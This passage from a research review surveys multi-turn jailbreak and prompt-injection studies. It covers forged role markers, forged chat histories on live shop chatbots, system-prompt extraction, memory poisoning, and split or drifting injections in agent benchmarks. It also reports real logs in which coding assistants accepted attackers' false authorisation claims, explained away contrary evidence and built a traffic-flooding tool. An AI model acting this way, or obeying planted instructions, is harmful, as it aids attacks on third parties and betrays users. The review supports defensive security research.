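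The conversation history still has an effect. In the replay experiments, deleting or reordering earlier turns reduced compliance with an unchanged final request, which extra attempts cannot explain. However, the available numbers support the objection that the gap between the two published rates greatly overstates how much the history contributes.

### Equal budgets and stricter judges

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an attack's success rate comes from the test conditions. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set.

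In the generous setting, each attack used its original configuration, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the limited setting, every attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and it could not start again after failing. Zhang and colleagues also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which three different judges all had to agree that the attack had worked. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

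| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo looks like the weakest attack under the original conditions, but it is the second strongest under the strictest ones. Foot-In-The-Door drops from second place to last. The range of results also narrows, from 24–81% to 8–25%. Someone who saw only the original results could easily conclude that GPT-5 usually fails against a patient attacker.

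The method of judging success often affected the results more than the budget did. Across the four models tested, requiring three judges to agree lowered Foot-In-The-Door's success rate by 59 to 69 points, while limiting its budget lowered it by at most 7.5 points. The budget limit had a larger effect on X-Teaming, lowering its rate by 16 to 31 points. These attacks can restart or change course when an attempt fails, and having fewer exchanges gives them fewer chances to do so.

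The three-judge figures may somewhat understate the success of attacks with lenient judges. An attack's own judge both scores it and determines when it stops. If that judge marks a success too early, the attack ends before later turns that might have met the stricter standard.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Crescendo's prompt writer repeatedly with the same general strategy, relying on random word choice for variety. After several runs, it did about as well as a system that planned a different strategy for each run. So part of the apparent benefit of planning comes from repeated sampling.

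*MT-JailBench* shows that the search budget inflates multi-turn success rates. But all five of its attacks are conversations, and even its limited setting allows ten exchanges. It has no single-message attacks with the same budget, so it cannot show whether ten turns in one conversation achieve more than ten separate attempts.

### A test that would settle it

The missing experiment needs to keep the harmful goals, attacker model, judge and message limit the same, and vary how the attacker may use the messages. The numbers in this table are invented.

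| How the attacker uses its messages | Goals reached out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Sends one message and stops | 5 |
| Sends ten, each in a new conversation, without reading the replies | 25 |
| Sends ten, each in a new conversation, after reading all earlier replies | 40 |
| Sends ten in one continuous conversation | 45 |

The middle rows show where the 40 extra goals between the first row and the last come from. Repetition accounts for 20, learning from the replies for 15, and keeping everything in one conversation for 5. Only those last 5 could come from the model's reading of the history. A report in the usual style would compare just the first and last rows and give a ninefold increase, without separating these causes.

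The last row could also be lower than the one above it, in which case the attacker would do better to start a new conversation each time. Refusals stay in a continuous conversation, and in some of the replay experiments an earlier refusal made the model less likely to comply.

A difference of five goals in 100 could easily be due to chance. Suppose 15 goals were reached only in the continuous conversation and 10 only in the separate attempts. If both methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 42% of the time. With 1,000 goals, a split at least as uneven as 150 to 100 would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

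The judge should read the same amount of text for the single messages as for the conversation. Some attacks collect harmful information in harmless-looking pieces, and an attacker can assemble those pieces from ten separate conversations as well as from one. If the judge read the whole conversation at once but scored the separate replies one by one, the test would overstate how much the conversation helps the attacker.

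The comparison also depends on whether the budget counts messages or tokens. Because the history is resent with every message, a ten-turn conversation processes 5.5 times as much text as ten separate exchanges, if all messages and replies are the same length. An attacker who pays by the token could make many more separate attempts for the same money.

Where developers should focus their effort depends on where most of the gain comes from. If it comes from repetition and learning, the most useful measures are limits on attempts and monitoring that follows an account across conversations, because a detector that resets with every session would miss an attacker who keeps opening new ones. If it comes from the conversation history, shorter or better protected histories should help more.

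### What developers report about current models

Some developers now publish results by number of attempts. The multi-turn test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses attackers that probe the model and adjust to its answers. When attackers get n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in Astra's training. The test leaves out the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the finished product.

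The same card also reports prompt injection results for repeated attempts. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions to estimate how often at least one of 15 attacks on a scenario would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks. The two tests use different attacks, but a reader who saw only the 99.79% figure could easily underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

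Other results in the card are averages over messages. For conversations about mental health and self-harm with simulated users, OpenAI reports the share of the model's replies that comply with its policies. The share of whole conversations without a violation is probably lower.

Comparisons with older models also need care. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having attacker models search for ones that worked on earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly on it, as the card acknowledges. OpenAI's account of how it prepared Astra for release says that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and this comparison may have the same problem. The account also says that OpenAI has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations, where an attacker who keeps starting new ones would leave evidence.

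Anthropic also tests both formats, and its summaries describe the results mostly in words. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, performed about as well as Sonnet 4.6 in multi-turn tests, although Anthropic says the newer model tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns but gave fewer failed or borderline answers in a new multi-turn test on elections.

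In Anthropic's September results, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in whole conversations. The two measures can therefore change differently within one family of models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat application improved both. Cisco measured its attack success rates without such a prompt, so they are probably higher than the same attacks would achieve in a well-configured product.

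Cisco's leaderboard combines single-prompt and multi-turn tests into one score, with equal weight for each. By that formula, the May results would give GPT-5.4 about 86 out of 100. Sambamoorthy and colleagues call any score of 85 or more excellent, although nearly a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded. A strong result on single prompts can hide a weak one on conversations, which is the problem Conley and Chang warn about.

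*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions. The test estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Measuring the attacker's costs avoids the choice between testing single messages and testing whole conversations. An attacker with a fixed budget will use one long conversation or a hundred short ones, whichever is cheaper, so a good estimate would cover both.

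## Experiments with injections that arrive through documents, web pages and tools

The attackers in Cisco's tests typed their own messages and read each reply. An attacker can also leave text in an email or on a web page for someone else's assistant to read. Most experiments on such attacks use agents, models that can call tools such as a calendar or a bank's payment system. An agent that accepts a false claim can use these tools to act on it immediately.

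### How the benchmarks score an attack

Researchers mostly use two public test sets, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read an email and add the meeting it mentions to the calendar. The tester has added a line to the email asking for a second entry, a reminder to water the plants. AgentDojo scores the attack and the user's task separately. The attack succeeds if the reminder is in the calendar, and the user's task succeeds if the meeting is there as requested. In the actual test cases, the planted request is for something harmful, such as a payment to the attacker.

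*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out every step of the planted task. It also measures how many user tasks each agent completes without an attack. Without this baseline, a low score on user tasks during an attack could mean either that the attack disrupted the agent or that the agent was already bad at the tasks. InjecAgent measures only whether the attack succeeds. Its cases cover direct harm, such as a money transfer, and data theft.

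Both benchmarks score only actions, so they miss a planted claim that an agent has accepted but not yet acted on.

### One text that imitates a conversation

A third party who cannot talk to the agent can still put an invented conversation in a document. In the *ChatInject* experiments, the attacker controls one tool result and cannot see the user's request or the system prompt. The planted text contained either a bare instruction or an invented seven-turn conversation leading up to one. Chang, Jun and Lee tested each version as ordinary text and with forged role markers, which imitate the hidden codes that separate system, user and assistant text in the model's input. The table gives the average attack success rates for six open models.

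| Planted text | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction, ordinary text | 5.2% | 15.1% |
| Bare instruction, forged role markers | 32.1% | 45.9% |
| Invented conversation, ordinary text | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Invented conversation, forged role markers | 39.0% | 52.3% |

The forged markers had the larger effect, raising the success rate by 19 to 45 points. A model uses such markers to tell where a tool result ends and a user's message begins, so a convincing forgery can make it treat a stranger's text as the user's. When the researchers rewrote the markers in look-alike characters, the attack succeeded about as often as the bare instruction in all three models they tested. Slightly altered copies of the markers still worked, however, so removing only exact copies from retrieved text would not stop every attack.

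On its own, the invented conversation raised the attack's average success rate on AgentDojo and lowered it on InjecAgent, but results varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, the ordinary-text conversation succeeded 60.9% of the time against Qwen3-235B and 1.8% against Llama 4 Maverick. Adding more invented turns hardly changed the success rate.

Agents completed fewer of their users' tasks even when the attack failed. With nothing planted, the six agents completed an average of 63.5% of the users' tasks on AgentDojo. The bare instruction in ordinary text cut this to 46.4%, although the attack almost never worked. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, carried out only 0.3% of the planted tasks, but its completion rate for users' tasks fell from 66.7% to 19.6% because it made needless tool calls and stopped early. With forged markers, the agents completed an average of 32.6% of users'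 tasks under the bare instruction and 36.9% under the conversation.

*TopicAttack* (2025) assumes an attacker who can edit one page and knows nothing about the model, its role markers or the user's question. The planted text again contains an invented conversation, which moves from the subject of the page to the attacker's request. On 510 direct-harm cases from InjecAgent, the attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 78.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a bare instruction and 55.7% for the best older method. On three of the four large open models tested, the bare instruction already succeeded more than 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The main results do not include a score for how well the model completed the user's task.

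An invented conversation in ordinary text raised attack success in *TopicAttack* but lowered it on the same benchmark in *ChatInject*. The two experiments used different models, and the text in *TopicAttack* also included a reminder meant to keep the model on the planted request. Removing the reminder cut success by about 26 points in one defended set-up. An invented conversation evidently also needs suitable content to work.

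A longer history does not always help the attacker. *TopicAttack* also tested a chatbot with a real history, in which four harmless questions and answers about the page came before the planted text. Success against GPT-4.1 stayed near 100%. But when the application repeated the user's question after the page, a common defence, the history lowered the success rate from 61.9% to 34.4%. The rate also fell for the two small Llama models given the same test. The earlier turns may have helped the defence by giving the model more evidence of what the user wanted.

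Each of these attacks succeeds or fails when the model reads a single text. The attacker invents the conversation turns in that text and cannot adjust them to the model's replies. These experiments therefore measure how strongly models respond to text that looks like a conversation, and they are weaker evidence about a takeover that develops over several real turns.

### One text that cites a real conversation

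An attacker who can read a user's conversation can refer to real events in it. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attacker who might have gained access through a malicious plugin or a compromised retrieval system. The attacker reads five messages of a harmless conversation but cannot change them. Later, the attacker plants one text that cites a detail from the conversation, such as a failed transfer, as a reason for an action the user never authorised.

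A history integrity check would find nothing wrong in this case, and checking the cited detail would confirm that the detail is true. The injected assumption is that the failed transfer justifies the new one. In the refund example, a stranger who had read the chat could truthfully mention the coffee grinder and its purchase date, but neither fact would show that a manager had approved anything.

The abstract of *ContextLure* gives a success rate of 67.4% on AgentDojo, about twice the rate in its own main table. There, the attack succeeds in 33.8% of cases overall, and 67.4% is the share of user tasks that the agent completed during the attack. The table covers one model, Qwen3.5-27B:

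| Attack | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's standard injection | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| ChatInject | 32.3% | 85.8% |
| ContextLure | 33.8% | 87.3% |

Reading the victim's conversation therefore raised the attacker's success rate by only 1.5 points over ChatInject on each benchmark. On AgentDojo, attack success rates for the other three models compared ranged from 11.2% for GLM-5.1 to 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

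A further test measured the effects of the real detail and the attacker's presentation of the request separately. A plain injection succeeded 24.6% of the time. Adding only a real detail raised this to 29.5%, changing only the presentation raised it to 38.0%, and doing both raised it to 44.6%. The detail added 5 to 7 points and the presentation 13 to 15. Han and colleagues give no case counts or margins of error for these figures, and under two of the five defences they tried, the text without the real detail succeeded slightly more often. Most of the attack's strength seems to come from its wording, which an attacker can write without access to the conversation.

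The agent completed 67.4% of users' tasks, down from 73.7% under the standard injection. It completed both the user's task and the attacker's in 16.3% of runs, up from 5.2%. Such cases are hard to notice because a user who gets the requested result has little reason to look further.

However, some of the figures behind the 16.3% are impossible if they describe the same runs. In the Slack tests, the agent supposedly completed both the user's task and the attacker's in 47.4% of cases, although the attack succeeded in only 40.8%. In the banking tests, the attack succeeded in 74.7% of cases and the user's task in 85.5%, so both must have succeeded in at least 60.2%, but the table gives 51.7%. Han and colleagues left unresolved errors out of some totals, which may explain the mismatch.

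A public competition that also let attackers see the whole conversation had much lower success rates. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and the attack met rules on concealment. These figures include clumsy attempts, so they probably understate what a skilled attacker can do. They still suggest that a rate of 87% on one open model is a poor estimate for agents in general.

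### One instruction in several pieces

A filter that checks each document for hostile instructions may miss one that is split across passages. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by dividing an instruction into two incomplete pieces, surrounding them with harmless filler, and adding a prompt to combine them. The attacker could plant text in emails, code repositories or Slack messages but could not change the user's request.

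Before the real attack, the attacker could also run the target agent up to 129 times, see which tools it called, and revise the text, which many third parties could not do. This is realistic if the victim uses a product that anyone can buy and configure the same way, but much less so if the agent is private to a company.

The experiments tested each of the seven models on 81 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. With about 8,000 tokens of filler, the attack succeeded in 61.4% of cases on average, ranging from 8.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 91.4% for Gemma 4 31B. The main baseline, which used the same kind of search but kept the instruction whole and added no filler, succeeded in 32.8%. Splitting the instruction into pieces without any search succeeded in 5.1%.

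The 61.4% figure applies to an attacker who has rehearsed the attack. If 129 runs were independent, a success rate of 0.74% per run would produce at least one success in about 61% of cases. The comparison with the whole instruction is fairer because both attacks used a search. The comparison with the unsearched pieces mixes the benefit of learning from feedback with the benefit of many more tries.

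A test on four of the models separated the effect of splitting the instruction from that of adding filler:

| Planted instruction | No filler | About 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| In pieces | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Longer text did not help when the instruction was left whole, and splitting the instruction did not help without filler. Lee and colleagues chose the four models with the largest gains in the main test, so the 75.3% is higher than it would be for a typical model. Some pieces were also more complete than intended. When the researchers removed one piece from attacks that had worked, up to 29.3% still succeeded, depending on the model and the setting.

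The attack also worked when the pieces were in separate tool results instead of the same document. It succeeded in 40.7% of cases with the same total amount of filler and in 47.6% with twice as much. This version is closer to an attack across several steps, since the agent must remember one piece until it finds the other. Separating the pieces did not make the attack stronger on average. Success fell from 71.6% to 3.7% for Qwen3.6-27B but rose from 58.0% to 70.4% for GPT-4.1. The separate version also repeated each piece and added an introductory text, so the distance between the pieces was not the only difference.

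In the main test with 8,000 tokens of filler, the agents completed 49.4% of users' tasks. The main results do not include a completion rate without an attack, so they do not show how much the attack reduced task completion.

### Attacks that continue over many steps

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 644 test cases in which an attack can continue over several steps. The user is the attacker in two of the five attack types, while in the other three hostile material reaches the agent through its environment. One of these three, task injection, links the attacker's goal to the user's request through a series of plausible intermediate actions. The table compares its success rate with that of a single planted instruction.

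| Model | Single instruction | Task injection over up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.1 looks almost immune to the single instruction, but the longer attack succeeds in more than a fifth of cases. This difference cannot be attributed to length alone, because the single instruction was a fixed text, while a model planned the longer attack and revised the planted material after seeing what the agent did. Success also rose with the number of turns allowed, reaching about 80% for GPT-4o at five turns and levelling off near 90% for Qwen-3 at three, but each extra turn gave the attacker another opportunity as well as a longer history.

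Objective drifting is the attack type closest to an injected assumption. Text in product descriptions and search results gradually changes the agent's goal, for example from finding the cheapest product to favouring a brand. No single passage has to look hostile. The attack succeeded in 92.2% of cases against Qwen-3, 73.7% against GPT-5.1, 15.8% against Gemini and 5.3% against Claude.

Claude's results also show that resistance to one kind of attack can reveal little about resistance to another. Claude resisted every task injection, but false notes planted in its long-term memory succeeded in 38.8% of cases. Attacks in which a malicious user split a harmful job into tool calls that looked harmless separately succeeded in 73.3%. The overall scores in *AgentLAB* also need some care, since GPT-5.1's is 69.9% but its five individual rates average 60.2%.

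Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences against single injections do not reliably stop longer attacks. In their tests, though, a detector that checked retrieved text for malicious instructions cut the success rate of task injection from 79.9% to 12.7% on GPT-4o and from 93.1% to 6.9% on Qwen-3. These attacks apparently still contained passages that looked hostile on their own. The detector was less effective against planted memories, where the success rate on GPT-5.1 fell only from 51.3% to 38.5%. The defence results do not show whether the agent still completed the user's task, which matters because Chang, Jun and Lee found that detectors often stalled the agent by deleting an entire tool result after one alarm.

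*ROPE* (2026) reran the task injections from *AgentLAB* against a defence that tracks where each value in an action came from, such as the account number for a payment. None succeeded against the three models tested, though the result comes from the defence's own designers. Spreading an attack over more steps need not help against this kind of check. It changes what the agent reads and when, but the account number still comes from a stranger's email, which is what the defence checks.

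Giving an agent more turns does not necessarily make it easier to hijack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) found that success rates were stable across limits of three, five and seven turns. The position of the planted text in the sequence of tool results mattered most, and cleaning only the first result would have covered 67% of the successful injections. These findings do not contradict *AgentLAB*, which varied how many turns the attacker could use rather than how long the agent could work.

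A test in which the user is the attacker gives cleaner evidence about conversation length. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote each of 365 harmful agent tasks as a sequence of messages with the same goal, averaging 3.19 turns. Attacks succeeded more often against all six models when spread over several turns. The increase averaged 16.1 points and ranged from 8.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

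Because the goals match, this comparison avoids one of the problems with Cisco's. But the rewriting changed the number of turns and also hid the purpose of the task, for instance by giving a harmful command a harmless name and calling it later. A model might have accepted some of these disguised tasks in a single message.

In a smaller experiment on 70 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li, Yu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of conversation length by keeping the original attack turns and inserting simple, unrelated tasks between them. The attack still succeeded more often as the conversation grew, but the increase was larger when they split the harmful task itself into more turns. They suggest that the unrelated tasks make it harder for the agent to track where the attack is heading. A third party cannot insert tasks into someone else's session, but a user who makes several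 requests in one conversation may separate the parts of a planted attack in a similar way.

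## What has been observed in deployed chat applications

Kaya and colleagues studied chatbot plugins already in use, whereas benchmarks such as AgentDojo test applications that researchers built for testing. They counted the websites that run each of 17 plugins, installed every plugin on their own test site, and inspected the traffic between the browser and the chatbot. They left out large support platforms such as Zendesk, which they considered less prone to these flaws, so their results describe cheaper products.

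### How many websites accepted a forged history

Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a web page's code. The researchers searched for these markers in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of pages from 38.3 million domains, and found them on 10,417 websites. The April 2025 edition contained 17,474 such websites.

Sites with a marker do not always have a working chatbot. When the researchers visited 200 of these sites at random, 162 displayed a chatbot and 125 of those chatbots answered. Several owners had run out of credit with OpenAI. In automated tests of three popular plugins, between 53% and 96% of the chatbots worked.

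Eight plugins accept a conversation history from the browser without verifying it, and their markers appeared on about 8,000 sites. At the measured rates, roughly 5,300 of those sites would have had a working chatbot. All eight plugins accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. None showed the forged messages in the owner's dashboard, so a shop owner who looked up the conversation behind a strange refund would not see what caused it.

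### One forged message on live sites

The researchers then tested 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. They added one forged message telling the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, followed by a short user message. This worked on 56% of the sites when the forged message had the system label and on 55% when it had the assistant label. At least one of the two versions worked on 219 sites, or 73%. Asking for the system prompt without a forged message worked on 1%.

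That gap probably overstates the effect of the label, because the forged messages also contained a pretext that the plain request lacked, and the pretext may have been enough for some chatbots. The researchers also had no copies of the real system prompts to check the texts they obtained against. But 76% of the texts closely matched known templates, mostly the plugin vendor's own, so most were probably genuine.

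The same match means the leaks revealed few secrets. The result is still serious because the attack needed only one request with one false entry in the history, and no real conversation beforehand.

### What the forged label adds

Kaya and colleagues built a copy of a typical shop chatbot and gave it the same instructions under different roles, to separate the effect of the role label from the effect of the wording. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, ten times in each set-up. In one task, the attacker wanted the chatbot to write computer code at the shop's expense. In another, the chatbot had a tool that posts routine notices to one Slack channel, and the attacker wanted it to post a harmful link to the whole company. The table shows how often each attempt worked.

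| Attacker's goal and the shop's system prompt | Forged system message (5 OpenAI models) | Forged assistant message (11 models) | Ordinary user message (11 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, basic prompt | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Code, stricter prompt | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Code, prompt that forbids coding | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Tool misuse, basic prompt | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Tool misuse, stricter prompt | 40% | 67% | 38% |
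| Tool misuse, prompt that forbids coding | 60% | 71% | 37% |

The first column covers only OpenAI's models because Anthropic's and Google's interfaces rejected extra system messages at the time. Several recent Claude models accept them.

In their summary, the researchers report that forging the history made attacks three to eight times as successful, and that unauthorised tasks such as coding succeeded in 25% to 100% of cases when the role boundaries were broken, against 0% to 25% when they were intact. The higher range fits the table's results for forged system messages, but forged assistant messages succeeded less often, at 15% to 59%. For tool misuse, the forged assistant message raised the average success rate from 37% to 62%, less than double, because several models already obeyed the ordinary message.

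Individual models often misused the tool in every run of a set-up or in none. Claude Sonnet 4 never misused it when the instruction came from the user and always did when the instruction came in a forged assistant message. Gemini 2.5 Pro misused it every time in both cases. Verifying the history would therefore have protected Claude Sonnet 4 in this test, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each set-up was run only ten times, however, so a model that never misused the tool could still have a true misuse rate of up to about 26%.

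Stricter system prompts greatly reduced coding but did not reduce tool misuse, which is closer to the refund example. A shop that tightened its chatbot's system prompt could easily but wrongly believe it had also protected its payments.

All of these attacks planted an instruction, and none tested whether a chatbot would treat a forged statement as true, such as a fake earlier message in which it confirmed that a manager had approved a refund. Forged replies had little effect in the false-premise experiment, but those replies contradicted well-known facts. Nobody has measured how often a forged approval would work on a live shop site.

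### Customer reviews that reach the chatbot

A third party does not need access to the history if the chatbot reads text that anyone can post. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can collect text from the shop's website to help the chatbot answer questions. In the researchers' tests, all 15 collected customer reviews and comments along with the shop's product descriptions, without separating the two.

Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most popular plugin. Reviews were visible on 36 of them. They asked the chatbots on those 36 shops about customers' complaints, and 13 gave specific details from the reviews. The finding that 13% of shops expose their chatbot to third-party text comes from this test. Among shops that display reviews, the share is more than a third.

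The true share could be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. The sample of 100 also leaves a margin of error of about 7 points, and all the shops used the same plugin. The researchers planted nothing, so the figure measures exposure, not how many attacks would work. They also asked what customers complained about, and a chatbot can report a complaint without accepting it as true.

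In their own test shop, the researchers posted a review containing an instruction to look up a rival brand and show the results to the customer. Here, too, the success rate depended on the role the application gave the text. The attack worked in 6% to 13% of runs when the review had the tool role, depending on the system prompt and the formatting, and in 28% to 41% when the application added the review to the end of the system prompt. Seven of the 17 plugins put collected text under the system role.

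More capable models could be easier to mislead this way. With the review in the system prompt, the attack never worked on GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the basic prompt, it worked nine times out of ten on Claude Sonnet 4 and every time on OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers attribute this to the stronger models being better at following instructions in the system prompt.

A planted review also lasts longer than a forged history, which affects only the attacker's own conversation. The plugin stores the review with the rest of the shop's text and can retrieve it for any later customer who asks about that product. Most of the plugins do not log what they retrieve, so the shop's owner would struggle to trace a manipulated answer back to the review.

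### What the vendors fixed

The researchers reported the forged-history flaw to the eight vendors in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the vendor of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation history to its own servers. It also added stricter prompts that forbid coding, probably because its customers had reported real abuse.

In April 2025, the plugin was on about 7,600 sites, more than half of the roughly 13,300 that used one of the eight plugins. Because the vendor runs the chatbots itself, the fix should have reached every site using the plugin without any action by the owners.

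The developer of the largest WordPress plugin said that some features depend on being able to modify messages, and only made the plugin log a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six plugins had no fix when the study appeared. Together, the seven plugins were on about 5,700 sites. The researchers also told two vendors about the risk from customer reviews, and neither had acted on it.

No one appears to have repeated this count. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, November 2026), which is about protecting conversation histories, still cites the plugin study as its evidence from real products. A more recent audit, *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), examined a different problem. It found that 21 of 42 chat platforms sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' exact prompts. These companies can read part of a conversation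 but cannot change it. In the *ContextLure* experiment, reading alone gave an attacker only a small advantage.

*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a similar flaw at a large company, the train operator Eurostar. The customer's browser sent the whole chat history with every message, and the server signed messages that had passed its content filter. But the server checked the signature only on the newest message, so a customer could rewrite all the earlier ones. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners used this flaw to obtain the chatbot's system prompt and the name of its model.

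Donald saw no other customer's data, and TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* says that Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to its customer database. The server also accepted made-up conversation identifiers, which might have let someone plant text in another customer's chat, though Donald did not test this. Pen Test Partners published the flaws in December 2025, after confirming that Eurostar had fixed them.

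A developer of the testing tool Promptfoo, who writes as mldangelo, objects that most of this was not a vulnerability. The developer argues that a public help chatbot with no tools and no private data can do little harm, and that anyone can already steer it by typing something different. The developer is right that Eurostar's chatbot could do little harm, but underestimates the effect of the forged label, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4 show.

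The danger of an altered chat history depends largely on what the chatbot can do. In April 2025, Kaya and colleagues found active tools in 144 chatbots from the most popular plugin, about 2% of the sites that used it. But the plugin had offered tools for only about two months, and 42 of the 144 chatbots already had custom ones, for jobs such as tracking orders.

### Planted notes in saved memory

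An attacker can use an assistant's saved memory to influence future conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies using this technique for advertising. Some websites have a button for summarising the page with an AI assistant. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled message that asks for the summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

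The attacker writes one message and never sees the reply. The user sends that message with a click, so the model receives it as a user message. Training the model to prioritize users over web pages therefore doesn't protect against the attack. If the assistant saves the text to memory, it treats it as the user's own preference in later sessions. In Microsoft's demonstration, the assistant's saved memories afterwards listed the website as a trusted source.

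This is very close to an injected assumption. The note can be a claim about who is reliable, and it affects answers to the user's later questions. Some of the messages also included whole paragraphs of marketing copy for the assistant to remember as fact.

Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies. All the companies were real businesses, including at least one security vendor, and several promoted health or financial services. Ready-made software for adding such buttons was freely available.

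The count covers only attempts, not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. It has added filters to Copilot, and users can view and delete what the assistant has saved.

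Every message in the collection contained an explicit request to remember something. Microsoft advises security teams to search for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". If Microsoft found its own examples that way, it would have missed any text that stated a falsehood and relied on the assistant to save it without being asked.

Security researchers have shown that planted memories can be used for more than advertising. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven weaknesses present in ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-5. According to Tenable, an attacker could use them to steal private information from a user's memories and chat history, and some would let the attack persist. Like the Gemini and Claude Code cases described earlier, these are demonstrations by researchers and do not show that criminals have used the method.

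### What attackers told their own assistants

Records of real attackers at work are rare. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on logs that attackers left on their machines while using programming assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In these logs, the user is the attacker, and the victims are people outside the conversation.

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found that attackers often just claimed to own the systems they were targeting, or said the work was part of a security competition or an authorised search for flaws. It found no elaborate technical tricks. In many cases, the assistant did not request proof. These claims work like the manager's approval in the refund example.

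In the clearest case, a bulk-mail operator wanted to send millions of messages to old addresses under subject lines about an account update. The assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service and called the plan close to phishing. The operator argued, and the assistant kept its main objection. After the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of the service, the assistant withdrew its objection completely and declared the subject lines accurate.

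The assistant also explained away evidence against the claim. The data files carried the names of other companies and products, and the assistant suggested that these were just labels chosen by an internal team, although the operator had never said so. In the false-premise experiment, a reply like this would have received the highest severity score. Unlike the refund chatbot, this assistant had evidence against the claim and had already cited it.

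Another operator asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test protection on their own home network. The assistant built a basic version and began to object only later, as the operator's requests made the real purpose clearer. It kept objecting despite repeated assurances, but the operator already had the tool. Recognising an attack from the accumulated conversation is of limited use if the assistant has already delivered the harmful part.

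Attackers also divided work between sessions and files, so no single conversation contained the whole plan. One framework, Hephaestus, split its attacks across more than a dozen agents with narrow jobs and 15 written procedures. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models refused any of this work.

These logs also include a case where the user planted the claim in saved memory. A fraud operator stored a note saying that all targets had been approved in advance and that the assistant should not question the operator's intentions. Each new session then began with the note in memory, so the operator did not have to argue for the authorisation again.

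The assistants sometimes refused. One asked for written authorisation before it would test a company's systems. Another refused to run an attack on a live website. In other conversations with the same operator, however, it accepted short statements such as "my own server" and then tried passwords. After one model refused, an attacker switched to a model without safety training, which did the work.

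Cisco Talos concludes that the models' safeguards gave little protection and that most of the attackers got what they wanted. It does not say how many attackers or conversations the collection includes, or what share of requests the models refused. The logs also come only from people who carelessly left them where others could find them. In the bulk-mail log, the assistant reversed its answer immediately after the false claim, but nobody has replayed the conversation without that claim, so some other argument might have had the same effect one turn later.

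### The Instagram takeovers and the attacks that nobody counts

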